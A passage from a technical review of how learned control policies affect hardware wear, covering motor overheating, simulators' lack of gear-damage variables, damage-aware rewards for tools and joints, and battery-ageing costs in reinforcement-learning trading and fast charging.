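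Training may also produce a cooler gait that the designers did not plan. Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) describes Tien Kung Omni, a humanoid that won a 400-metre race with its hands held near its face. Han Gang, an engineer at its maker, said that the team had designed a human-like arm swing but that the robot adopted this posture during simulated training. According to Han, it did so because swinging the arms quickly heats the shoulder motors and uses more energy. This is the company's own account and includes no temperature measurements.

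The alternative is to remove heat faster. If better cooling doubles g, a motor can produce twice as much heat at the same temperature. Because heat grows with the square of torque, this allows about 41% more continuous torque. Heat sinks are the simplest way to improve cooling. In an hour-long stall test, they kept the motors of Lupu and colleagues' larger Open Ant below their 80 °C cut-off.

Liquid cooling can remove much more heat. In *Investigations of a Robotic Testbed with Viscoelastic Liquid Cooled Actuators* (2017), a robot's actuators sustained large torques for long periods with the cooling on, but quickly exceeded safe temperatures with it off. The Chinese phone maker Honor used liquid cooling in its humanoid Lightning, which ran a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2026 in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. In *A robot ran a half marathon faster than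 a human* (Scientific American, 2026), the roboticist Yanran Ding said that motors could already manage short distances, but over longer ones "the cooling is the bottleneck".

Ségas and colleagues point out that liquid cooling adds weight, cost and power consumption. It also doesn't discourage a policy from using unnecessary torque, and it can't protect the gears from impacts.

### Avoiding shutdown and extending motor life

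These experiments show that a robot can work longer before it overheats, but none of them measured how long a motor lasts. A robot that avoids shutdown may put more total wear on its motors.

A common rule of thumb is that the life of a winding's insulation halves for every 10 °C increase in temperature. By that rule, two hours at 72 °C age the insulation as much as about 45 minutes at 86 °C. The Go2's comparison policy ran for only 19 minutes, and its motors were cooler than 86 °C for nearly all of that time. The asymptote policy may therefore age the hottest motor more on each battery charge, although the robot covers nine times the distance. Manufacturers often rate motor insulation for well over 100 °C, so the difference may not matter in practice, but only an endurance test could show whether it does.

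The temperature sensor may also miss the hottest part of the motor. In the motors that Kawaharazuka and colleagues used, the sensor is on the housing, while the heat comes from the windings inside. They model the two separately, and the values they give for one motor imply a time constant of about 2.5 seconds for the windings and about 5 minutes for the housing. At the highest load they allowed, that motor produces about 27 watts of heat, and its windings get roughly 32 °C hotter than its housing within several seconds. A controller that relies only on the sensor could let short bursts of torque overheat the windings repeatedly. Kawaharazuka and colleagues therefore estimate the winding temperature from the load and limit that instead.

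A cooler gait might also wear the gears faster. The policies on the A1 and the Go2 reduced heat by straightening the legs, and a straighter leg folds less easily when the foot lands. In Qian and colleagues' simulations, the peak vertical force on the feet stayed about the same, but the robot took more steps per minute, so the gears went through more load cycles. Neither group measured the loads on the gear teeth. A robot that used to stop after 19 minutes and now walks for almost three hours takes many more steps in a day, and its gearboxes may become the next parts to fail.

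## Why simulators miss wear

An engineer cannot use an ordinary robot simulator to check whether a gait damages the gearboxes, because the simulated gears are as good after a million steps as after one. The simulator has no variable for damage, and if a programmer adds one, the law that links load to damage is usually unknown for that gearbox. A worn gearbox also responds differently from a new one, so a policy that suits the machine at first may not suit it later.

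### No variable for damage

Two of the most widely used tools for training robot policies are MuJoCo, a physics engine from Google DeepMind, and Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's framework for training robots on graphics cards. MuJoCo added its detailed motor model only in version 3.7.0, released on 14 April 2026 (MuJoCo *Changelog*, 2026).

Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo DC Motor Model* describes an option to simulate how a motor winding's electrical resistance rises with temperature. Warming the winding by 60 °C raises its resistance by about 23% and reduces a stalled motor's torque by about 19% at the same voltage. The model leaves out the weakening of hot magnets. It also leaves out the reduction in current that protects many real motors near their temperature limit, so a simulated motor can keep working at temperatures that would stop a real one.

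Users can add backlash, the small gap between gear teeth, by splitting one joint into two. They can also add a friction model that reproduces sticking at low speed. But they choose the gap size and friction coefficients in advance, and simulated use does not change them.

Isaac Lab's *isaaclab.actuators* lists standard actuators with settings for stiffness, damping, friction, rotor inertia, delay, and limits on torque and speed, but none for temperature, backlash or wear. NVIDIA's *Newton Actuators* describes a newer, experimental design that delays the command, calculates a torque and then limits it. Both can use a neural network trained on recordings from a real actuator. If that actuator was worn, the network may reproduce its behaviour, but the simulated part will not wear any further. Researchers who want a policy to respond to temperature usually have to add a thermal model themselves,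 as Müller and colleagues did for Olaf's neck.

*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), from Holiday Robotics, describes simulated factory jobs that can continue for hours without a reset. The simulator tracks the actuators' current, winding temperature, friction and hydraulic force. The paper reports no internal actuator states in LIBERO, RoboCasa365 and ManiSkill3, three established benchmarks for robot arms. Long runs could expose a policy that slowly overheats its motors. But motors cool down and hydraulic force fades, and none of the listed states records permanent damage. The benchmark measures completed jobs, speed and motor energy, so a policy that ruins its gears could still score well.

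Adding a variable takes very little code. For humanoids that swing from bar to bar, *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026) describes a simple stand-in for motor temperature,

I ← I + Δt × (ρ/T_charge − I/T_leak),

where ρ is torque as a share of the motor's maximum and I always stays between 0 and 1. The value rises under load and leaks away at rest. With the constants that the researchers estimated from real failures, a steady load of 20% of maximum torque eventually fills it, and the reward penalises high values.

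A damage variable could work in the same way but without the leak, because cracks do not heal:

D ← D + Δt × c × |τ|ᵐ.

This would also fix the slow feedback, because the program could penalise each small addition to D as soon as the load occurs. A proper fatigue calculation counts load cycles instead of time. That takes more work but is a standard procedure, while finding c and m is harder.

### An unknown damage law

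Engineers can fit a motor's thermal model in hours, as Ségas and colleagues did for the Go2. The motor's sensor provides a new measurement every few seconds, and the same motor can warm up and cool down many times without harm.

Engineers learn almost nothing about a gear's lifespan until it fails, and each gear can fail only once. A gear that lasts ten million steps would take 58 days to break in a robot walking non-stop at two steps a second. Identical parts also fail at different times, so bearing manufacturers commonly rate a bearing by the number of turns that 90% of a batch will survive. To estimate m, engineers therefore have to break several units at each of at least two loads.

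Heavier loads can shorten the test. With m equal to 9, doubling the load would cut the 58 days to less than three hours. Engineers then need m to convert the result back to normal loads, and if they assume 9 when the true value is 8, they will overestimate the gear's life by a factor of two. A heavy load may also snap a tooth that would have failed through slow surface wear in normal use, in which case the test measures the wrong kind of failure.

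The exponent in the damage law affects which movements a policy should avoid. Suppose a joint carries a load of 1 for 90% of the time and a load of 3 for the other 10%, with load cycles occurring at a constant rate. Under a cubic damage law, the ordinary load causes 0.9 × 1³ = 0.9 units of damage and the heavy load causes 0.1 × 3³ = 2.7 units, or 75% of the total. The heavy load accounts for only half of a squared-torque penalty, because 0.9 × 1² and 0.1 × 3² both equal 0.9.

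Suppose another gait spreads the effort evenly, with a steady load of 1.34. Its squared torque also averages 1.8, so both gaits receive the same penalty. The table compares the damage they do.

| Exponent | Share of damage from the heavy load | Total damage, uneven gait | Total damage, steady gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (same as squared torque) | 50% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 75% | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 99.95% | 1,969 | 14 |

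The steady gait does a third less damage if the exponent is 3, and about 140 times less if it is 9. A designer who does not know the exponent can still tell that the steady gait does less damage, but not how much speed or accuracy is worth giving up for it.

### Remaining life as a reward

Researchers have trained policies with an explicit damage law, though for a simpler object than a gearbox. In *Prolonging Tool Life*, Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm to use plastic tools in ways that made them last longer. Their reward includes the tool's remaining useful life, an estimate of how many more times the robot could repeat the task before the tool breaks.

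After each simulated attempt, the program calculates this life in four steps:

1. Finite element analysis divides the tool into many small pieces and calculates the stress in each piece over time from the forces on the tool.
2. Rainflow counting splits each stress history into cycles. If stress goes from 0 to 10, down to 6, up to 9 and back to 0, the method counts one large cycle between 0 and 10 and one small cycle between 6 and 9.
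3. The material's fatigue law and Miner's rule turn these cycles into the damage D to each piece.
4. The remaining life of each piece is 1/D − 1 further attempts. The tool's life is that of its weakest piece.

If one attempt does 0.001 units of damage to the weakest piece, for example, the tool has 999 attempts left.

The researchers did not know in advance what counted as a long life for each tool, so their program scores each result against up to 500 recent successes. A life near the bottom of that range scores about 0 and one near the top about 1. With a fixed reward such as 1 − 1/life, a policy gains almost nothing by doubling the tool's life, because the reward is 0.998 for 500 attempts and 0.999 for 1,000. Failed attempts earn no life reward, because a tool that the robot barely uses will last a long time. The program also shares the reward with earlier steps of the attempt, since damage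 may depend on how the robot first positioned the tool.

In one simulated task, the arm pushed a 2-kilogram cylinder across a carpet with one of four tools. Compared with policies trained only to complete the task, the new policies made the tools last 1.33 to 8.01 times as long and placed the cylinder about as accurately. In the other task, opening a door, two of the tools lasted 4.61 and 6.49 times as long. The policies did this mostly by using stronger parts of the tool.

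Wu and colleagues also trained policies to minimise torque at the end of the arm. These policies somewhat extended the life of three of the four tools but worked poorly on the fourth, because a contact that needs little torque can still concentrate stress in a thin part of the tool.

For the real tests, the researchers printed two of the tools and cut small notches in them so they would break sooner. The arm repeated each task until the tool broke or the test reached a set limit. The table gives the average number of successful uses over three trials.

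| Task | Task reward only | With remaining life in the reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing, tool 1 | 844 | 1,682 | 2.0× |
| Pushing, tool 2 | 281 | Over 900 | Over 3× |
| Door, tool 1 | 611 | Over 1,900 | Over 3× |
| Door, tool 2 | 522 | 824 | 1.6× |

The two "over" results are from tests that ended before the tools broke. The experiment is unusually direct evidence that a learned policy can reduce wear, because the researchers counted uses until failure instead of measuring torque or noise. The simulation correctly predicted which policy would be gentler, but not by how much. Its damage law was uncalibrated, and for tool 2 on the door it predicted a 6.49-fold gain when the real gain was 1.6-fold. The notches and the material data, which came from an earlier study, may each explain part of the difference.

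A robot's own joints would be a harder case than a tool. A tool is a single piece of one material, whereas a gearbox contains many parts that rub, roll and strike each other, and how long it lasts also depends on lubrication and temperature. The arm could protect a tool by turning it so that a thicker part took the load, but a knee has to carry the robot whichever way it moves. The real tests took 24 runs with cheap plastic tools, and a similar experiment with humanoid gearboxes would cost far more.

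The calculation would also need the forces on individual gear teeth, which ordinary robot simulators do not provide. Even for tools, Wu and colleagues could estimate stress only in simulation, so the finished policy could not respond to damage that had already happened. A cracked tool can work almost normally until it breaks, but a joint with worn gears may lose precision long before it fails.

### Worn parts change the machine

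Wear can loosen gear teeth, change friction and reduce the torque that reaches a joint. The policy's commands then produce different movements than they did in training. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) mentions a case involving OpenVLA-OFT, a large policy that controls robot arms from camera images and written instructions. Its developers retested it several weeks after training, found that it succeeded much less often at two-armed tasks, and blamed wear in a few joints.

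Researchers could correct the simulator with new recordings from the worn robot, but collecting them adds wear, and two humanoids broke during data collection for ASAP. Most researchers instead prepare the policy for a range of conditions or give it information about the actuators' current state.

The simplest preparation is domain randomisation, which here means weakening joints at random during training. Training covers many kinds of weakness, but the policy receives no input showing which joint is currently weak. It may therefore learn cautious movements that work tolerably in every case.

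Zhang and colleagues tested whether more information would help. Their policy includes a second network, HealthNet, which receives the robot's current observation and its last ten observations and commands. If a joint repeatedly moves less than it should in response to commands, HealthNet can infer that the joint is weak. It gives each joint a health value between 0 and 1, which the policy receives as an additional input. In simulation, the training program has access to the true values and can use them to correct HealthNet's estimates. On a real robot, only the estimates would be available.

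In the tests, weakened joints kept 70%, 50%, 30% or none of their strength. The researchers compared an ordinary policy, a policy trained with random weakening but without HealthNet, and their full method:

| Simulated task | Ordinary policy | Random weakening only | With health estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 on flat ground (score) | 12.37 | 18.22 | 36.07 |
| Two-legged Cassie on flat ground (score) | 14.89 | 16.86 | 52.14 |
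| Robot arm stacking cubes (success) | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

Random weakening alone helped the walking robots a little but did not help the arm with this task. Estimating each joint's health separately worked better than using one overall health value, which achieved 82% of the full method's performance. However, scaling down a joint's commands represents a weak motor better than a loose gearbox. Zhang and colleagues did not simulate growing backlash or friction and have not yet tested the method on a real robot.

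Sagar and Senanayake use measurements that many motors already provide. Their method, TeAR, leaves the original policy unchanged and adds a small network that receives the policy's commands along with each joint's temperature, current and supply voltage. The network can increase or reduce each command by up to 75% and shift it by up to 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. While all the readings are normal, a built-in gate passes the commands through unchanged.

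To train the network, the researchers assumed that a motor's response falls steadily from 100% at 43 °C to 5% at 75 °C. At 59 °C, the response is 52.5%. If the original command is 0.4, the network should learn to send 0.4/0.525, or about 0.76, so the arm still moves as intended. A command of 0.8 would have to become about 1.52, which exceeds the limit, so the network can only partly compensate.

In simulation, TeAR raised average success under heat, high current and low voltage in all 18 combinations of policy and task tested, though not under every condition. In a more detailed comparison using one policy, TeAR raised average success by 18.3 percentage points. An adaptive controller with access to the simulator's own measurements of the arm's response gained 15.5 points, and domain randomisation gained nothing. The domain randomisation results are identical to those for ordinary extra training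 in every reported figure, so this comparison may not show what well-designed randomisation can do.

The gains were smaller when the simulated motors did not follow the assumed heat curve. TeAR then raised success from 25.6% to 31.8%, while a calculation that simply inverted the assumed curve reached 30.6%. On a real arm, the researchers tested a lifting task 20 times in each condition. Success rose from 75% to 85% with a hot shoulder motor, and from 70% to 85% with both the shoulder and wrist motors hot. These gains are two and three more successful lifts, too few to establish the size of the effect.

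These tests covered temporary conditions, not permanent wear. A loose gear in a cool motor can leave all three readings normal, and TeAR then does nothing. The correction also puts the motor at risk, because larger commands to a hot motor usually increase its current and therefore its heat. The tests with different heat curves could not show this effect because they kept the simulated temperature fixed throughout each attempt. A robot that uses such a correction would still need a separate temperature limit.

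A robot could also retrain after a part fails. In *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues (2024) simulated hardware faults in a four-legged robot and a robot arm and let two standard algorithms continue training. Both algorithms recovered near-normal performance, within minutes on the simpler problem but only after days on the more complex one. Starting from the old policy was the safest choice for one algorithm on the four-legged robot, but both algorithms did best by starting from scratch when the arm's sensors gave corrupted readings. On a real machine, days of trial and error could wear out the parts that still worked.

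### Whether tolerating wear can hide it

Owners often notice wear when a robot starts to limp, drift or drop things. A policy that compensates well could remove these signs and delay a repair. This is an inference, because none of these studies tested when people notice a fault or how long a worn joint keeps working.

Compensation could also spread the damage. Suppose four joints share a load equally, and one weakens until it carries only half its share. If the other three make up the difference, each carries about 17% more. They wear 59% faster if wear rises with the cube of the load, and four times as fast if it rises with the ninth power. Zhang and colleagues designed their policy to shift effort towards healthier joints, but they measured only how well it performed the task, not the loads on those joints.

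The risk is probably greatest with domain randomisation, which can train a policy to tolerate a weak joint without estimating the joint's condition. HealthNet does estimate it, so an operator could schedule an inspection when, for example, one joint's value stays below 0.8 for a week. The robot could then keep working while the owner waited for a replacement part. Zhang and colleagues have compared HealthNet's estimates only with simulated weakening, so it is unknown how often it would miss a worn joint on a real robot or raise a false alarm.

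## Batteries aged by the way they are controlled

Battery ageing is easier to train against than gear wear in two ways. An engineer can measure a battery's remaining capacity by charging and discharging it fully, and researchers have published ageing formulas for common types of cell. A learned controller can still wear a battery out early, because the damage from each command depends on how the battery was used before.

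### Why trading overworks a battery

The owner of a grid battery can earn money through arbitrage, buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. Grid operators also pay for frequency regulation, in which a battery absorbs or supplies power according to a signal that changes every few seconds. Both kinds of income grow with use, so a controller that maximises income alone uses the battery whenever it can.

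In *Unlocking Extra Value from Grid Batteries Using Advanced Models*, Reniers, Mulder and Howey (2020) estimate from earlier laboratory data that one full cycle permanently removes about 0.0067% of a cell's capacity. They value lost capacity at €330 per kilowatt-hour, so a full cycle of a 1 megawatt-hour battery costs about €22. Suppose a controller buys 1 megawatt-hour for €40 and, after losses, sells 0.9 megawatt-hours at €50 per megawatt-hour. The trade earns €5 before ageing is counted, so a controller that treats ageing as free will make it, and the owner will lose €17.

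Cells also age while they rest, which is called calendar ageing. In the same data, an hour at full charge removes about 0.00042% of capacity, so 16 hours at full charge do as much harm as a full cycle. A controller that charges early and waits for the evening peak therefore ages the battery during the wait as well as during charging and discharging.

*Learning to control a battery through reinforcement* (Santos Neves, Čović and Cremer, 2025) simulates a home battery and compares its profits under different control policies with those of an imaginary battery that never loses capacity. A policy that ignored ageing earned 13% less than this ideal, while one that took ageing into account earned only 4% less and its battery lasted 20% longer.

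### Rainflow counting on a charge history

Deep cycles usually age a battery more than shallow ones that move the same amount of energy. Safarzadeh Ravajiri, Drgoňa and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Battery Dispatch with Exact Rainflow Degradation*, use the formula

capacity lost per cycle = 0.000524 × d^2.03

for a common lithium-ion chemistry, where d is the depth of discharge as a share of capacity. By this formula, one cycle with a depth of 50% does slightly more than twice the damage of two cycles with a depth of 25%.

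To apply such a formula to an irregular charge history, a program can use rainflow counting, as Wu and colleagues did for the stresses in a tool. For example, the charge might go from 20% up to 60%, down to 40%, up to 90% and back to 20%.

1. The program keeps only the turning points: 20, 60, 40, 90 and 20.
2. It looks for a swing that is no larger than the swings on either side. The drop from 60 to 40 covers 20 points, less than the 40-point rise before it and the 50-point rise after it.
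3. It counts this drop, together with the climb back to 60, as one full cycle with a depth of 20%, and deletes 60 and 40 from the list.
4. What remains is a rise from 20 to 90 and a fall back to 20, which make one full cycle with a depth of 70%.

The formula gives a loss of 0.002% for the small cycle and 0.025% for the large one. If the program had instead treated each of the four swings as half a cycle, it would have calculated about 12% less damage, because it would have counted a single deep charge with a brief interruption as two separate charges.

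This method does not fit easily into reinforcement learning, which needs a reward at every step that depends only on the current state and command. Suppose a battery is at 50% and the policy discharges it to 40%. If the discharge began at 60%, this step deepens the swing from 10 to 20 points. If it began at 90%, the step deepens the swing from 40 to 50 points and does about three times as much damage. Both cases have the same charge level and command, so a policy that receives only the charge level cannot distinguish them.

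The training program could wait until a cycle closes to subtract the damage, but a cycle may last hundreds of steps, and the algorithm would have to work out which of them caused the penalty.

### Three ways to put ageing into a reward

The simplest solution is a flat cost for every unit of energy that goes in or out. Cao, Harrold and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Energy Storage Arbitrage*, trained a policy this way on British electricity prices from 2015 and tested it on prices from 2016. Each training episode simulated 168 hours of trading. At the end of an episode, the program applied rainflow counting and a detailed ageing model to the whole week, then set the cost for the next episode:

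cost per kWh = capacity lost × price of capacity / total energy moved.

If a battery lost 0.1 kilowatt-hours of capacity in a week in which 2,000 kilowatt-hours went in or out, and capacity cost £300 per kilowatt-hour, the lost capacity would cost £30, or 1.5 pence per kilowatt-hour that went in or out.

Over the test year, the policy earned 58.51% more than a conventional optimiser that used the same price forecasts. Cao and colleagues report that leaving out ageing changed the profit by 5.13%. However, they used the flat cost to calculate every profit, so their results cannot show whether that cost is accurate for deep cycles. It probably isn't, because it is the same for ten shallow cycles as for one deep cycle that moves the same total energy. If the policy cycles the battery too deeply one week, the cost of all use rises the next, including for shallow cycles that did little harm.

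Kwon and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle-based Degradation Cost*, instead give the policy a short memory. Its inputs include the charge at the last three turning points, as well as the present charge, the electricity price and the regulation signal. They assume that a cycle of depth d costs α·e^(βd), where α and β depend on the type of battery, and charge the policy at each step for the increase:

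step cost = α·e^(β × new depth) − α·e^(β × old depth).

The program measures depth from the latest turning point. In the example above, the charge starts to rise at 40%, so the program measures from there. When the charge passes 60%, the small cycle closes and the program deletes both of its turning points. From then on it measures from 20%. With β at 1.3, the program therefore counts 0.23α of wear for the step from 60% to 70%, instead of 0.18α.

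Three turning points are too few when one small cycle sits inside another. Suppose the charge goes from 0% to 70%, then to 20%, 60%, 40% and finally 90%. By the time the charge turns at 40%, the program has dropped the first two turning points, 0% and 70%. It therefore measures the final rise from 20% and gets a depth of 70 percentage points, whereas full rainflow counting gets 90.

Kwon and Zhu trained their policy on seven days of real prices and regulation signals, and tested it on 60 other days with a simulated 200-kilowatt-hour battery. On 73% of the test days, it did better than a policy trained with the flat cost, and this rose to 82% when they doubled α. Most of the gain came from less ageing rather than more income. The policy made fewer small reversals, and during one period of high prices it discharged in a single long swing while the flat-cost policy kept fluctuating.

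*Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasa, Deulkar and colleagues, 2026) studies two batteries that share a regulation signal. Together, the batteries must follow the signal as far as their charge and power limits allow, so the policy decides only how to split the work. To handle cycles inside cycles, the program keeps a full list of open turning points, and it gives the policy the latest one for each battery.

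The reward at each step is the negative of Kwon and Zhu's step cost, summed over the batteries. Kwon and Zhu present this cost as exactly equivalent to rainflow damage, while Srinivasa and colleagues call it a proxy and calculate the real damage separately after training. "Proxy" is more accurate, because the step costs omit part of the formula that can reverse its effect.

### The formula decides which cycles look cheap

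A controller can often choose between one deep cycle and several shallow ones that move the same energy. Kwon and Zhu argue that their formula favours the deep cycle. With their β of 1.3, one full cycle costs e^1.3 = 3.67, in units of α, while two cycles of half the depth cost 2 × e^0.65 = 3.83. With β at 3, the full cycle costs 20.1 and the two shallower ones 9.0, so the preference reverses. The two options cost the same at β = 2 ln 2, about 1.39, which is slightly above their value.

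The formula assigns less wear to one deep cycle than to two shallower ones because it counts α even for a cycle of zero depth, since e^0 is 1, and two cycles count that amount twice. But a battery that neither charges nor discharges has not completed a cycle, and laboratory tests generally find that deep cycles do disproportionate damage. The preference for deep cycles is therefore more likely to come from the formula than from the battery's chemistry.

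The step costs leave out the fixed charge. They start at zero when the battery switches between charging and discharging, so they add up to α(e^(βd) − 1) over a swing. They total 2.67 for the full cycle and 1.83 for the two shallower cycles together. Kwon and Zhu's reward therefore favours shallow cycles, the opposite of what they say about the underlying formula. Both versions discourage needless reversals, which may be why the trained policy still behaved as they expected.

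The table compares six ageing formulas. Srinivasa and colleagues used the one in the last row to score their finished policies. Each row has its own units, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Cost of a cycle of depth d | One full cycle | Two cycles of half depth | Ten cycles of a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| d (flat cost) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| e^(1.3d) | 3.67 | 3.83 | 11.4 |
| e^(1.3d) − 1 | 2.67 | 1.83 | 1.39 |
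| e^(3d) | 20.1 | 9.0 | 13.5 |
| d^2.03 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 1/(1.4d^(−0.501) − 1.23) | 5.9 | 2.7 | 3.1 |

A controller that uses the formula in the second row should save its energy for one deep cycle, while one that uses the formula in the fifth should trade small amounts often. The choice of formula matters especially in frequency regulation, because the signal produces many very shallow cycles, and the formulas differ most on these.

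### When a higher reward means more ageing

Srinivasa and colleagues compared their learned policy with two simple ones. The naive policy splits the work in proportion to capacity. The greedy policy picks the split that gives the best proxy reward at the current step. The researchers tested all three on an artificial signal with nine pairs of battery sizes, then on a real signal with eleven pairs.

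On the artificial signal, the learned policy aged both batteries less than the naive policy did in eight of the nine cases, and in those eight it reduced total damage by about half to nearly nine tenths. On the real signal, it aged both batteries less in all eleven cases and reduced total damage by 21 to 55%.

The exception shows that a better proxy reward does not always mean less aging. With capacities of 3 and 5 units, the learned policy earned a much better proxy reward than the naive one but aged both batteries more. Damage was 0.19 instead of 0.16 in one battery and 0.157 instead of 0.15 in the other. The greedy policy gives stronger evidence, because it earned a better proxy reward than the naive policy in all nine artificial cases but aged both batteries more in six of them.

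The table shows four of the twenty cases. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better. Each damage figure is the total for both batteries.

| Signal and capacities | Reward, naive | Reward, greedy | Reward, learned | Damage, naive | Damage, greedy | Damage, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 3 and 5 | −41.64 | −28.41 | −24.57 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Artificial, 50 and 50 | −12.23 | −11.34 | −9.90 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
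| Real, 10 and 10 | −7.01 | −5.81 | −5.79 | 0.0125 | 0.0094 | 0.0096 |
| Real, 100 and 100 | −7.03 | −6.84 | −6.82 | 0.0151 | 0.0087 | 0.0068 |

With two 50-unit batteries, the greedy policy improved the proxy reward by 7% but increased total damage by 38%. The mismatch between the step costs and the scoring formula may explain part of this. The step costs always favour shallower cycles, but the scoring formula assigns more damage to ten cycles at a tenth of full depth than to two at half depth. A policy can therefore improve its reward while doing more damage by replacing medium cycles with many tiny ones.

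On the real signal, the learned policy exactly matched the greedy policy's reward and damage in four of the eleven cases, so Srinivasa and colleagues overstate their results when they say it consistently outperformed both simple policies. With two 10-unit batteries, it earned a slightly better reward than the greedy policy but did slightly more damage. Its advantage was clearer with large batteries, where it did up to 22% less total damage than the greedy policy.

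The tests make the gains hard to judge. Srinivasa and colleagues trained and tested the policy on the same real recording of about 13 days, so it may do less well on a new signal. They also do not report how much of the signal each policy served. Because a full battery cannot absorb power and an empty one cannot supply it, a policy that often lets one battery fill up or run out forces the pair to do less work. This would reduce ageing even if the policy did not share the load any better. The reward does not penalise this, and they suggest adding a penalty for missed regulation in future work.

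### Training on the full count

Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues count a battery's cycles exactly instead of using a separate proxy for damage. Their program simulates a day for a home battery with solar panels, in 96 steps of 15 minutes, then adjusts the policy to lower the sum of the electricity bill and the ageing cost. The program uses the battery's equations to calculate directly how each command affects that sum, so this is not reinforcement learning.

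Rainflow counting makes that calculation difficult. In the earlier example, raising the 60% turning point to 61% deepens the small cycle by one point. But slightly changing the charge between turning points doesn't alter any cycle, so the program can't learn how to improve from most of the day's steps. The researchers therefore train it using the exact effect at the turning points and an approximate penalty on changes in between, while still calculating the total damage exactly.

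Tests of the method covered 3,650 simulated battery-days and used data from ten households in California, Colorado and Arizona. The policy came within 3.33% of a conventional solver's performance and took 62 seconds instead of 9.7 hours. That speed matters more to a company that plans the next day for thousands of batteries than to the owner of a single battery, who can leave a solver to run overnight. *Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Arbitrage in the Day-Ahead and Real-Time Markets* (Kumar, 2021) also found that learned trading policies behaved much like those of a conventional optimiser once both included ageing.

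### What lost capacity should cost

Even an exact count of damage has to be converted into money. Most researchers use depreciation, which spreads the battery's purchase price over its life. If a battery costs €1,000 and its owner retires it after it has lost 20% of its capacity, each percentage point lost costs €50. Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues similarly price ageing from the cost of replacement. They argue that this puts ageing and electricity in the same units, so nobody has to tune a weight between them.

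Kumtepeli, Hesse and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Depreciation Cost is a Poor Proxy for Revenue Lost to Aging*. Suppose the €1,000 battery could earn €6,000 over its life, or €300 for each percentage point of capacity it loses. A trade that earns €100 per point looks profitable at the depreciation price of €50, but it uses up capacity that could have earned €300 later.

Kumtepeli and colleagues simulated a battery's whole life with different prices on ageing. The optimiser had an exact copy of the simulated battery's ageing model, so errors in that model could not affect the result. Lifetime income was highest when ageing was priced at about six times the depreciation price. With an interest rate of 5%, which makes distant income less valuable, the best price was about three times the depreciation price. They say that a badly chosen price can reduce profit by 30 to 50%.

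The best weight was close to the battery's lifetime income divided by its purchase price. An owner cannot know that ratio in advance, so the researchers estimated it from the income earned per unit of ageing over the past year and kept updating it. This method earned €1,528.90 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, almost as much as the €1,529.30 earned with the best fixed weight. But the simulation reused a single year of prices, which made the past year an unusually good predictor of the next.

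The argument also assumes that income stops when the battery wears out. If the owner can immediately buy an identical battery at the same price, wearing one out sooner only means replacing it earlier, so depreciation is the right price for wear, ignoring interest. The higher price suits an owner who cannot easily replace the battery, or who expects the next one to earn less. Real owners are probably in between, so a designer needs to know their plans before setting the weight.

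### A year of trading on real cells

All the learned controllers described so far aged only simulated batteries. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, says that a laboratory test of 20 years of grid use on real batteries takes about two years and is prohibitively expensive.

Reniers and colleagues ran a shorter test, on real cells but without a learned policy. They gave an optimiser the 2014 Belgian electricity prices in advance and had it plan three schedules for a year of trades. The first ignored ageing, the second included a flat cost for energy and power, and the third used a physical model of how a film grows on the negative electrode and traps lithium. They ran each schedule on two cells in a room at 25 °C and measured the cells' capacity every month.

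| Schedule | Predicted capacity loss | Measured capacity loss | Income in the test year, per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores ageing | 11.9% | 14.4% | €11.70 |
| Flat cost | 3.4% | 2.5% | €9.40 |
| Physical model | 2.0% | 1.7% | €11.00 |

The schedule that ignored ageing earned the most in the test year. If its cells kept losing capacity at that year's rate, they would lose 20% in about 17 months, after earning roughly €16 per kilowatt-hour. The schedule with a flat ageing cost would earn €76 per kilowatt-hour over its lifetime, and the one with a physical ageing model would earn €129. These totals are extrapolated from a constant rate of capacity loss, but ageing often speeds up late in a battery's life.

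The flat cost protected the cells mainly by reducing how much they were used. For each full cycle's worth of energy, they lost as much capacity as the cells whose schedule ignored ageing. This comparison is imperfect because the researchers also kept the flat-cost cells between 10 and 90% charge. The schedule based on the physical model reduced the damage per cycle. After the equivalent of 386 full cycles, its cells had lost 0.6% of their capacity, while the flat-cost cells had lost 2.5%.

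It did this by often charging only partway, using lower power and leaving the cells almost empty between trades. Rewards based only on cycle depth, such as those of Kwon and Zhu and of Srinivasa and colleagues, would not capture part of this benefit because they don't penalize leaving a battery at full charge. Kwon and Zhu's policy did reduce a separate measure of stress from high charge, but only as a side effect of removing unnecessary cycles.

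The simulations ranked the three schedules correctly but got the amount of damage wrong. They also overestimated the income from the schedule that ignored ageing by about two thirds, because the real cells reached their voltage limits before they were full or empty. A policy trained in a simulator with the same flaw would learn to rely on energy that a real battery cannot deliver.

### Learned fast charging

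Fast charging involves a similar trade-off between speed and battery life. At high currents, especially in the cold, lithium can build up as metal on the negative electrode instead of moving into it. This lithium plating can sharply accelerate capacity loss and make the cell unsafe. If the anode overpotential, a voltage at the negative electrode, falls too low, it indicates a risk of plating, but commercial cells have no sensor to measure it.

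Yuan, Li and Zou (2026), in *Filter-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Battery Fast Charging*, trained a policy that needs only measurements available in ordinary battery systems. They first ran a charger that could read the overpotential and kept it at a safe level, and they recorded the highest voltage it reached at each stage of the cell's life. The policy's reward favoured reaching the target charge quickly but penalised voltages above the recorded value for a cell of that age. The safe voltage changes as the cell wears, so a policy trained only on a new cell could cause severe plating in an old one.

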